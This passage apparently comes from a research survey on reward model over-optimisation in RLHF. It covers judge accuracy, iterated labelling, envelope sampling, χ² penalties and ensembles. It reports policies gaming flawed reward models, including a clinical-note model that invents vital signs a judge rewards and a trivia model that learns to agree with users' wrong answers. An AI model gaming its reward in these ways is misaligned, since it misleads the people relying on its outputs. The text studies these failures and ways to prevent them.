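High variance helped most early in training. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when policies were trained on the proxies rather than on the gold model. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Higher variance therefore seems to make a policy improve faster, but accuracy still limits how much it can improve before over-optimisation sets in.

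In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench benchmark ran from 65 to 91. The best reward model depended on the policy. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it raised the proxy reward the most, but without a matching rise in the gold reward.

### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

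In their 2026 experiments on creative writing, Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges produced worse policies. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the policies between 0.6 and 8 billion. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, labelled the training data for the smaller judges. Half of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the rest gave only the verdict.

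At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then trained policies by DPO on the judges' verdicts about new pairs of stories. They rated the resulting policies by Elo, with the gold judge deciding each comparison. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons. The table gives the peak rating of policies trained with the answer-only judge minus the peak rating of those trained with the reasoning judge.

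| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
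| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with the answer-only judge were better than those trained with the reasoning judges in seven of the eight settings, with an average advantage of 126 points across all eight. They also lost less after their peak, falling by an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges.

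One run, with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each, shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by the judge it was trained with rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate tournament and are not comparable with those in the table.) At step 460, a policy trained with the untuned version of the judge had a higher gold rating, 542, even though the untuned judge was only about 60% accurate, against 83% after tuning. The ratings fluctuate, though, and ten steps earlier the tuned judge's policy was still ahead.

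The researchers also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step 250 version trained a better policy than the step 300 version. This is a reason to test intermediate versions, but only weak evidence against preferring more accurate judges in general, since the step 250 version was still far more accurate than the initial judge.

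Raychev and colleagues suggest how mistakes could matter differently in training. In DPO, giving a pair the wrong label changes the update by

β · ∇Δ,

where Δ is how much further the policy has shifted towards the better response than towards the worse one, in log-probability. The damage depends on the direction of this gradient. If a judge's mistakes are scattered, their effects may largely cancel out, but if it always favours the same stock opening, each mistake pushes the policy the same way. The researchers had no measurements with which to test this explanation.

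They also give reasons for caution about the reversal itself. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts and the reasoning judges learned by RL, so the difference may come from the training method instead of the reasoning. The gold judge is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, and might give higher scores to policies trained with similar judges. The intervals in the table account for the choice of comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

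A follow-up with a different, 235-billion-parameter judge was inconclusive. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The gold ratings also seem not to reflect an obvious flaw. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak had the same opening line. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on fixed data can fail to predict a trained policy's rating, but weak evidence that answer-only judges produce better writing.

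### Which tests predict policy quality

Accuracy predicts policy quality much better when the reward models differ widely in quality. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy by PPO against four reward models of similar size, whose accuracies on a cleaned version of Anthropic's preference data were about 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%. In the same order, human evaluators preferred the resulting policies' answers to the dataset's chosen ones 51%, 58%, 80% and 80% of the time, and preferred the dataset's answers 25%, 22%, 8% and 2% of the time. The average proxy reward during training was a poor guide to policy quality, since it was highest for the worst reward model and lowest for the best.

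Among good reward models, the relation between accuracy and policy quality is weaker. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took nine reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each to choose training pairs for DPO. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. Five of the policies scored above the model they started from, and the other four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores.

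Plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes was the best predictor in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any type of prompt on which the reward model is weak. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots against one another had almost no predictive value. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, so the test matched the outcome unusually well.

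Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for tests that predict over-optimisation itself. They ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics problems, using 14 reward models. For each, they calculated γ, the area between the gold and proxy reward curves divided by the area under the gold curve. γ counts cases where the gold reward only lags behind the proxy reward, as well as cases where it falls. It predicted accuracy after optimisation well, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO, but calculating it takes about 500,000 scored answers per reward model. They therefore checked which smaller tests agreed with it. The table gives r² for five of their 16 test designs, using one of their two policies.

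| Correct answers in each test item | Wrong answers in each test item | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

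The top row is RewardBench's design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model can score well or badly on it for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Tests with several answers from many different models did best. However, Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only for its agreement with γ. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for results after PPO, on which another design exceeded 0.83.

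Wen and colleagues also found that going from two responses per prompt to five only modestly raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 113 reward models. It tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, mostly on prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. The average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results after best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy with an average task score of 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced policies that scored around 60. The paper reports the best version of the policy from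 each training run, so these results would not show any later decline.

That plateau did not hold when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, results after PPO dropped sharply, and some of the top scorers on the benchmark hardly improved the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the reward model itself. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly states that current benchmarks "do not accurately predict the performance of the RL models" trained with the reward models they rank.

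### Accuracy on the wrong responses

These findings are compatible with the idea that a reward model's convergence rate limits optimisation, because accuracy on a fixed benchmark measures neither squared error nor coverage. The convergence theorems concern squared error, and coverage determines whether a low error on the test data carries over to the optimised policy's responses. More comparisons might therefore still help, even if accuracy hardly predicts how good the policy will be.

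Squared error does detect score gaps that are too small. On the same responses, the standard deviations of the proxy's scores and the gold scores can differ by at most the typical error ε. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the accurate model with small gaps had a standard deviation of 0.33 and the gold model had one of 0.51, so ε was at least 0.17 despite the perfect ranking.

But low error does not guarantee fast training either, because as a reward model converges, its variance approaches that of the gold reward, which may itself be low. Conversely, the reward model trained only on the policy's responses had a standard deviation of 0.79, so its error was at least 0.29, yet the gold reward still rose faster under it. The reward model's error therefore does not determine how fast early training goes, and the convergence rate has more to do with how far optimisation can go.

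Several results support the point about test data. When Razin and colleagues ranked five trained reward models by accuracy, the ranking on the policy's responses was nearly the reverse of the ranking on the dataset's responses, and the models that were accurate only on the dataset led to poor policies. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for PPO compared highly ranked responses with middling ones, which fits the earlier finding that errors among the best responses do the most harm. For best-of-N, which moved the policy less, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative.

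One of their results complicates the reply. Accuracy did not consistently predict the outcome better when they drew the test responses from the model they went on to optimise instead of using the original benchmark. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. However, they drew those responses before optimisation, so the test may have included few of the kind the model later learned to produce.

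A more direct test would measure how often the reward model agrees with the gold judge on the policy's own responses throughout training. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct this for their judges, but they could not reliably match each verdict to its responses from the surviving records. Their reasoning judges may therefore have been more accurate on human stories but less accurate on the stories that the policies learned to write.

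## Can fresh labels keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes?

A reward model trained once becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so new labels have to correct those scores before further optimisation makes such responses common.

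Under the change-of-measure bound, fresh labels could help because the multiplier √C depends on how far the policy is from the distribution that supplied the labels. At 10 nats, C is at least 22,000. If developers cover the same distance d in four equal steps and collect new labels after each one, the policy is never more than about 0.6 nats from the latest labels, and C can be as low as 1.9.

### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

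Gao and colleagues used their fitted RL law, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each begins with a newly trained reward model. One round gains

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

so k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at d = 4.5 (20 nats) with a gold reward of 1.8. Four rounds over the same distance would give a gold reward of 4.3. The peak would also be four times as high and at four times the distance.

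The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay constant. The first assumption is plausible because d grew roughly in line with the number of RL steps in the 2022 runs. The second means that the fourth reward model scores the third policy's responses as accurately as the first reward model scored the original policy's. Later reward models can be trained on more data, which should lower β, but a better policy's responses are also more alike and harder to rank, which could raise it.

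The formula can't hold for every k, because the reward it predicts at a fixed distance would grow without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when rounds become too short, but didn't know at what length. The ceiling of 1.41d for normally distributed gold rewards gives a rough limit. In the example above, the formula exceeds that ceiling once there are more than about 12 rounds.

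The α term doesn't contain k, so adding rounds doesn't reduce the errors it captures. Gao and colleagues place regressional error in this term, although that attribution is doubtful for RL. Each new reward model has its own noise, and each round wastes the same share of its optimisation on that noise. More labels per round would reduce the noise.

### Weekly updates

Developers were already retraining reward models when Gao and colleagues made this prediction. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically retrained them every week, with crowdworkers comparing responses from the newest models. The Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

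*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that data from Anthropic's updated models contained many more high-scoring responses than the original data, which should help a reward model learn to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the updated models to those trained only on the original dataset. However, their ratings didn't match the improvements that the reward models predicted, so retraining had not closed the gap between proxy and true quality.

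More frequent retraining works better, according to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), but it takes more compute because each round trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. The paper's method avoids this by updating both models continuously as labels arrive. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the Anthropic and Llama 2 work, so *RLHF Workflow* (2024) provides an open recipe for repeated rounds.

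### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to carry information from one round of RLHF to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they had the gold model label pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

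| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly better than using the latest round |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest one, the mean or minimum of all scores, or one with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; with larger ones, the mean and minimum came close to pooling the data |
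| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest one, or a point in between | The original policy was the most reliable start |

In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence however the comparisons were combined, as long as the policy restarted from the original. With pooled data and restarts, the gold reward at a given divergence improved every round, but by less each time, and for most methods the gains were small after the third. Every design still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds.

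By the fourth round, pooling gives the reward model four times as many comparisons as well as fresher ones, which confounds the two effects. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons partly separate them. These runs still did much better than the first round, so fresh labels helped by themselves. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so it is unclear how much of pooling's further advantage came from the extra data alone.

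Starting each round from the latest policy comes closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances are additive, but it gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When each round started between the previous starting point and the latest policy, results improved steadily on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

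This is not a clean test of the formula, which also predicts a loss if each round goes far enough past its own peak. Rounds of 6,000 steps under a weak penalty may well have done so. But the policies also became less varied as training continued, leaving fewer distinct responses to choose from in later rounds, which conflicts with the assumption of constant coefficients.

The KL penalty also limits total drift less when each round measures divergence from its own starting policy. The ideal policy in each round is the previous one reweighted by an exponential of the reward, and these weights multiply across rounds. If the reward model stayed the same, four rounds at a penalty of β would end at the same policy as one round at β/4. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by always measuring divergence from the original policy.

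Retraining may never converge, even if developers repeat it without limit. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models that change the data they later learn from. Under certain smoothness conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model, one that would not change if developers retrained it on the responses it led to. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in those responses. PPO generally violates this, since a slight change in scores can lead to a very different policy. Even a stable reward model could underrate good responses that its policy never produces.

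### Which responses to compare

Xiong and colleagues analyse online RLHF when the reward is a weighted sum of p fixed features. In each round, two policies answer every prompt. The first is the exponential tilt for the current reward estimate. The second explores by giving responses that differ from the first policy's in features that earlier comparisons covered poorly. If the existing data have good coverage, the reference policy can serve as the second policy.

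Comparing answers from two policies can expose a flaw that the current policy repeats in every answer. Suppose it has learned to always include a table. Comparing two of its answers can't show that the reward model overrates tables, because both contain one, but comparing one of them with an answer from the reference policy can. Wolf and colleagues drew both answers from the latest policy, which may partly explain why keeping older comparisons helped.

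The analysis relies on a limit to how often new responses can surprise the reward model. For a new comparison, let the uncertainty be the largest possible ratio between the error in its score gap and the combined error on all earlier comparisons (the square root of the summed squares, plus a small regularisation term with weight λ). However the policy changes, the uncertainty can exceed a threshold c at most

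(3p / log(1 + c²)) · log(1 + 1/(λ log(1 + c²)))

times. With 4,000 features and λ = 1, that is about 15,500 times for c = 1 and 5.6 million times for c = 0.1. The number of possible responses doesn't matter, because each surprising comparison provides information about a direction in feature space, and there are only p independent directions. The numbers are large, but they mean that in this model the labellers eventually win the race. A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

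Xiong and colleagues also tested a version that repeats DPO with new labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO and won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction-following.

### Choosing labels before optimising

Repeated rounds of labelling reveal a flaw only after a policy has begun to exploit it. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask whether one well-chosen batch of labels could correct the reward model in advance. They start with a cheap judge (a language model with a scoring rubric), obtain true scores for a small number of responses, use those scores to correct the judge, and then optimise against it. They study which distribution, ρ, to draw those responses from.

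Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret by W · Var(e)/(2β). Var(e) is the variance of the corrected judge's error on ρ, and more labels can reduce it. The coverage factor W is the largest ratio between a response's probability under a possible optimised policy and its probability under ρ, so it depends on where the labels come from. Nobody knows the optimised policy in advance, so they assume a set of plausible rewards and choose ρ to minimise W in the worst case.

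For each response y, let E(y) be the highest probability that the optimised policy for any plausible reward gives it. The worst-case W is then the maximum of E(y)/ρ(y) over all responses. This maximum is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which is the sum of E(y) over all responses. It equals the average only when the ratio is the same for every response, so the ρ that minimises W is E(y) divided by its sum, which the paper calls the envelope distribution.

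Suppose there are only two responses and two plausible policies. One policy gives the first response 90% of the time, and the other gives the second response 90% of the time. The envelope samples each response half the time, so W is 1.8. If the labelled responses came from only one of the policies, W would be 9.

To make the envelope computable, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie near the original judge. Their differences from it may have a standard deviation of at most m on the judge-optimised policy's responses, and a range of at most S. If s is the probability of a response under the judge-optimised policy, the plausible reward most favourable to that response raises it alone, by

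σ = min(m/√(s(1−s)), S).

Optimisation then multiplies the response's odds by exp(σ/β), which gives

E = s / (s + (1−s) · exp(−σ/β)).

At β = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a response with a probability of 1% has E = 0.60, and one with a probability of 90% has E = 0.999. The envelope therefore samples rare responses almost as often as common ones. In practice, one can draw responses from the judge-optimised policy and keep the rarer ones more often. The method therefore requires one round of optimisation against the flawed judge.

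### The theorem on rare bad outputs

The case for the envelope is strongest in Dandapanthula and colleagues' model of K rare, overrated outputs, where a label corrects only the output it applies to. When optimisation is strong enough, the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels. The paper proves that no query distribution can improve on this order, because even if every draw is an overrated output, later draws mostly repeat earlier ones. Sampling from the base policy requires more labels, by a factor of one over the probability of an overrated output.

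The theorem assumes there is only one good output. The envelope can't distinguish harmless rare outputs from harmful ones until someone labels them, so it uses labels on both. In simulations with four bad outputs, which the judge overrated to different degrees, the envelope removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, within 32 when there were five, and within 64 when there were 13. Language has far more harmless rare outputs than that, so the method can work there only if each label also corrects the scores of similar responses.

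### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness, and GPT-5.6 Terra provided the true scores in place of physicians. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, including made-up ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and figures for four other vital signs, and the judge gave it full marks.

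Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's rubric to fix the mistakes the labels revealed, and then trained the note-writer by DPO. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs, and average quality was 0.651. After 128 updates with labels from the base policy, those figures were 19.8% and 0.563. With envelope labels they were 1.0% and 0.658, so envelope labels prevented the harm but barely improved on the untrained model. Eight labels were enough because the rewritten rubric applied to every note, whereas each correction in the theorem applies to a single output.

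An earlier version with different models gave a similar result. After training with base-policy labels, 17.4% of notes had at least three invented vital signs, compared with 0.2% after training with envelope labels, though the researchers ran this version only once.

The other experiment used trivia questions for which the user suggested a wrong answer. A 27-billion-parameter model could give either that answer or the correct one. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so optimising against it without correction raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Here each label corrected the score of one answer to one question, much as in the theorem.

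The table compares labels from the base policy, the judge-optimised policy and the envelope. The clinical results are for 192 notes after 64 updates.

| Source of labels | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Note quality | Wrong trivia answers after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29 | 0.589 | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
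| Judge-optimised policy | 1 | 0.680 | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 2.1% | 450 |

Labelling every trivia answer took about 32 times as many draws from the base policy as from the envelope. This is close to the ratio the theorem predicts, which is one divided by the base policy's 3.1% error rate.

Most of the benefit came from labelling what an optimised policy produces, which repeated rounds of RLHF also do. The envelope's extra weighting helped on the trivia questions but not on the clinical notes, where 17 of the 24 notes each method picked were the same. It helped most clearly in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. The judge-optimised policy mainly produced the most overrated one, so labelling its outputs corrected the score for that one and left most of the regret. Repeated rounds might find the others one at a time, but Dandapanthula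 and colleagues leave repetition to future work.

The assumption that the true reward lies near the judge usually can't be checked, because the judge may be furthest from the truth on responses that nobody has labelled. Allowing larger differences between the two makes the assumption safe but the regret bound useless. In the clinical experiment, both scores ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers set m to 1 and S to at least 2, so the true reward was certain to be in the plausible set. But with their other settings, the coverage factor W is at least about 390 million. The evidence for envelope sampling on real text therefore comes from the experiments, not the regret bound.

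## Which methods allow more optimisation against the same reward model?

Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, so developers often have to keep optimising against the reward model they already have. They can still change how the optimiser uses that model's scores. This can make the policy rely less on scores that are likely to be wrong, though it adds no information about what people prefer. In most experiments so far, such methods have mainly reduced the decline in gold reward after its peak, and have hardly changed the peak itself.

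### Lower scores for unfamiliar responses

A response can get a high score by luck if few comparisons are relevant to it. Pessimistic estimation replaces each score with roughly the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues show why this can matter with an example of four responses. Each response's reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

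| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the M comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. The estimate of the first weight therefore depends on a single label. C is better, but B wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When B wins, the fitted first weight is positive, so A or B gets the highest score, and a policy that picks it loses at least 1 compared with D. More comparisons between A and B would only make the estimate of the second weight more precise.

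For a response with features φ, the pessimistic score is

θ̂ · (φ − v) − f · √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v)).

Here θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, Σ describes how features vary within the compared pairs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the formula finite. The factor f comes from the convergence theorem for linear rewards and shrinks as M grows. The vector v holds the features of a reference response. Subtracting v helps because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses, so a feature that both responses share should not count as uncertainty.

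With C as the reference response and 10,000 comparisons, the second weight has a standard error of about 0.02, so D's score stays positive even after a deduction of two standard errors. The scores of A and B fall far below zero because one label gives very little information about the first weight. The pessimistic policy picks D, and its expected loss shrinks like 1/√M. With less data it might pick C, for a loss of only 0.1.

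In this example, pessimism removes a failure that more data of the same kind would not. But it can also steer the policy away from an unfamiliar response that the reward model is right to score highly. If B's win had reflected a real advantage, the pessimistic policy would still have avoided A and B.

The formula is impractical for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original policy can replace it, but this leaves open which penalty to use.

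### A penalty that matches the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and that developers should penalise the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Up to constants, this means subtracting (β/2) · C from the proxy reward, where C is the coverage coefficient.

The advantage is that C also appears in the bound on the reward model's error. A policy with coverage coefficient C can gain at most √C · ε from overrated responses. After the penalty, it gains at most

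√C · ε − (β/2) · C ≤ ε²/(2β),

however far it moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because it does not bound C. Adding the other sources of loss gives, for any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C*,

regret ≤ √C* · ε + (β/2) · C* + ε²/(2β).

The best choice is β = ε/√C*, which makes the bound 2√C* · ε. This bound is within a factor of eight of the loss that no method can avoid. Choosing that β requires knowing ε and C*, which developers usually don't know.

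The two penalties also differ greatly in how much optimisation can raise the probability of a rare response. Let w be the factor by which a response's probability rises. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy satisfies score = β log w + constant, so w grows exponentially with the score. Under a χ² penalty, it satisfies score = βw + constant (or w = 0 for low scores), so w grows only linearly. The table gives the largest possible w when scores lie between 0 and 1.

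| β | KL penalty, exp(1/β) | χ² penalty, 1 + 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |

At β = 0.1, the response in the earlier example, which had a reference probability of 10⁻¹², needed a reward lead of only 2.8 to make up half of the policy's output under a KL penalty. Under a χ² penalty, it would need a lead of 50 billion.

The penalties can differ in overall strength at the same β, so it is fairer to compare them over a range of settings. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example that allows this comparison. The reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two other responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All remaining responses have reward 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, and the reward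 model may then confuse the two.

If it does, the exponential tilt at β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, and the average gold reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The χ² policy gives that response 0.6% of the time and has an average gold reward of 0.50. A stronger KL penalty would have avoided the failure, but the KL policy gives the safe response at least 90% of the time only for β between about 0.11 and 0.22, while the χ² policy does so for β between about 0.003 and 0.31. The paper also constructs a harder case in which no β makes the KL penalty competitive.

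Huang, Zhan and colleagues turned the idea into χPO, a variant of DPO that replaces log w in the loss with w + log w. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. The table gives win rates against a baseline at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
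| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best win rates are nearly equal, so χPO did not measurably raise the peak. It delayed the decline at β = 0.05 and prevented a collapse at β = 0.005. But at the same β, χPO adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, so some of the benefit comes from stronger regularisation. The experiment also had no separate reward model to hold fixed.

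### The same penalty without training

Huang and colleagues apply a χ² penalty when selecting among sampled responses, using an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It works as follows.

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max((score − c)/β, 0) over the N responses equals 1. Each response's value in this average is its weight.
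3. Go through a set of N draws in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have. Return the first accepted response, or one more random draw if there is none.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.65, and the weights are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The target policy therefore picks the top response 62.5% of the time and the second-best 37.5%. At β = 0.02 it always picks the top response, as best-of-4 does.

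In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. In this method, β sets the strength, and a larger N only brings the result closer to the target policy. For a fixed β, the regret bound therefore holds however large N becomes. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level.

With ε = 0.01, C* = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound above gives a regret of 0.06. The corresponding figure for best-of-N is about 0.17 if the unknown constants are set to 1. On the same assumption, the method with the lower regret needs roughly 3,300 draws, compared with 280 for best-of-N.

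Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU exam benchmark, and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single draw from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

| Task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
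| GSM8K | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| MMLU | InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7% | +14.3% | +24.5% | +21.1% |
| MMLU | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| MATH | InferenceTimePessimism | +3.4% | +18.4% | +41.5% | +26.7% |
| MATH | Best-of-8,192 | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |

Only the difference on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, is clearly larger than the measurement error. In that case, the algorithm prevented the decline. In the four cases where best-of-N did better, it led by less than one percentage point, so pessimism reduced performance only slightly when the reward model was good.

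The comparison favours the new algorithm because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each task but a fixed N for best-of-N. A developer who could tune N as carefully might have stopped before the decline. Huang and colleagues did find their method easier to tune, since its performance hardly depended on N once they had fixed β.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues tried this in 2023, optimising either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-N. With PPO, it reduced over-optimisation, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation.

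Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separately pretrained language models, but that policies could still exploit errors all the members shared.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each of k members has an error variance of V, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average score is

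V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than 50%. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help if every model overrates the same response.

Ensemble members that learn from the same comparisons also share the noise in those labels. In the linear model with fixed features, training normally finds a single best set of weights, so five random seeds would give five identical reward models. Their agreement would not show how much error comes from having too few comparisons. Training each member on a different random sample of the data would reveal some of that error, but averaging the members would not remove it.

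Later results give little reason to expect more from ensembles. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiments, combining several reward models at best performed almost as well as training one on all the data. An ensemble can delay the decline, and sometimes prevent it, but developers have to train and run several models. Taking the lowest score also penalises an excellent response that just one model underrates.

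### Softer selection and stopping rules

In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Soft best-of-N makes a similar compromise during sampling. It draws N responses and picks response i with probability

exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β),

where rᵢ is its proxy reward. As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows it becomes a random draw. If N grows while β stays fixed, the result approaches the exponential tilt. Aminian and colleagues found in both theory and experiments that this softer selection reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

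In the earlier example, the reward model gives one bad output in 10,000 the top score of 1. Best-of-N reaches a peak gold reward of 0.980 near N = 100, then falls to 0.37 at N = 10,000. Soft best-of-N with β = 0.01 still reaches about 0.980 with 10,000 draws, and a χ² policy with the best β, about 0.0003, reaches 0.984. Both methods prevent the decline, but neither raises the peak by much.

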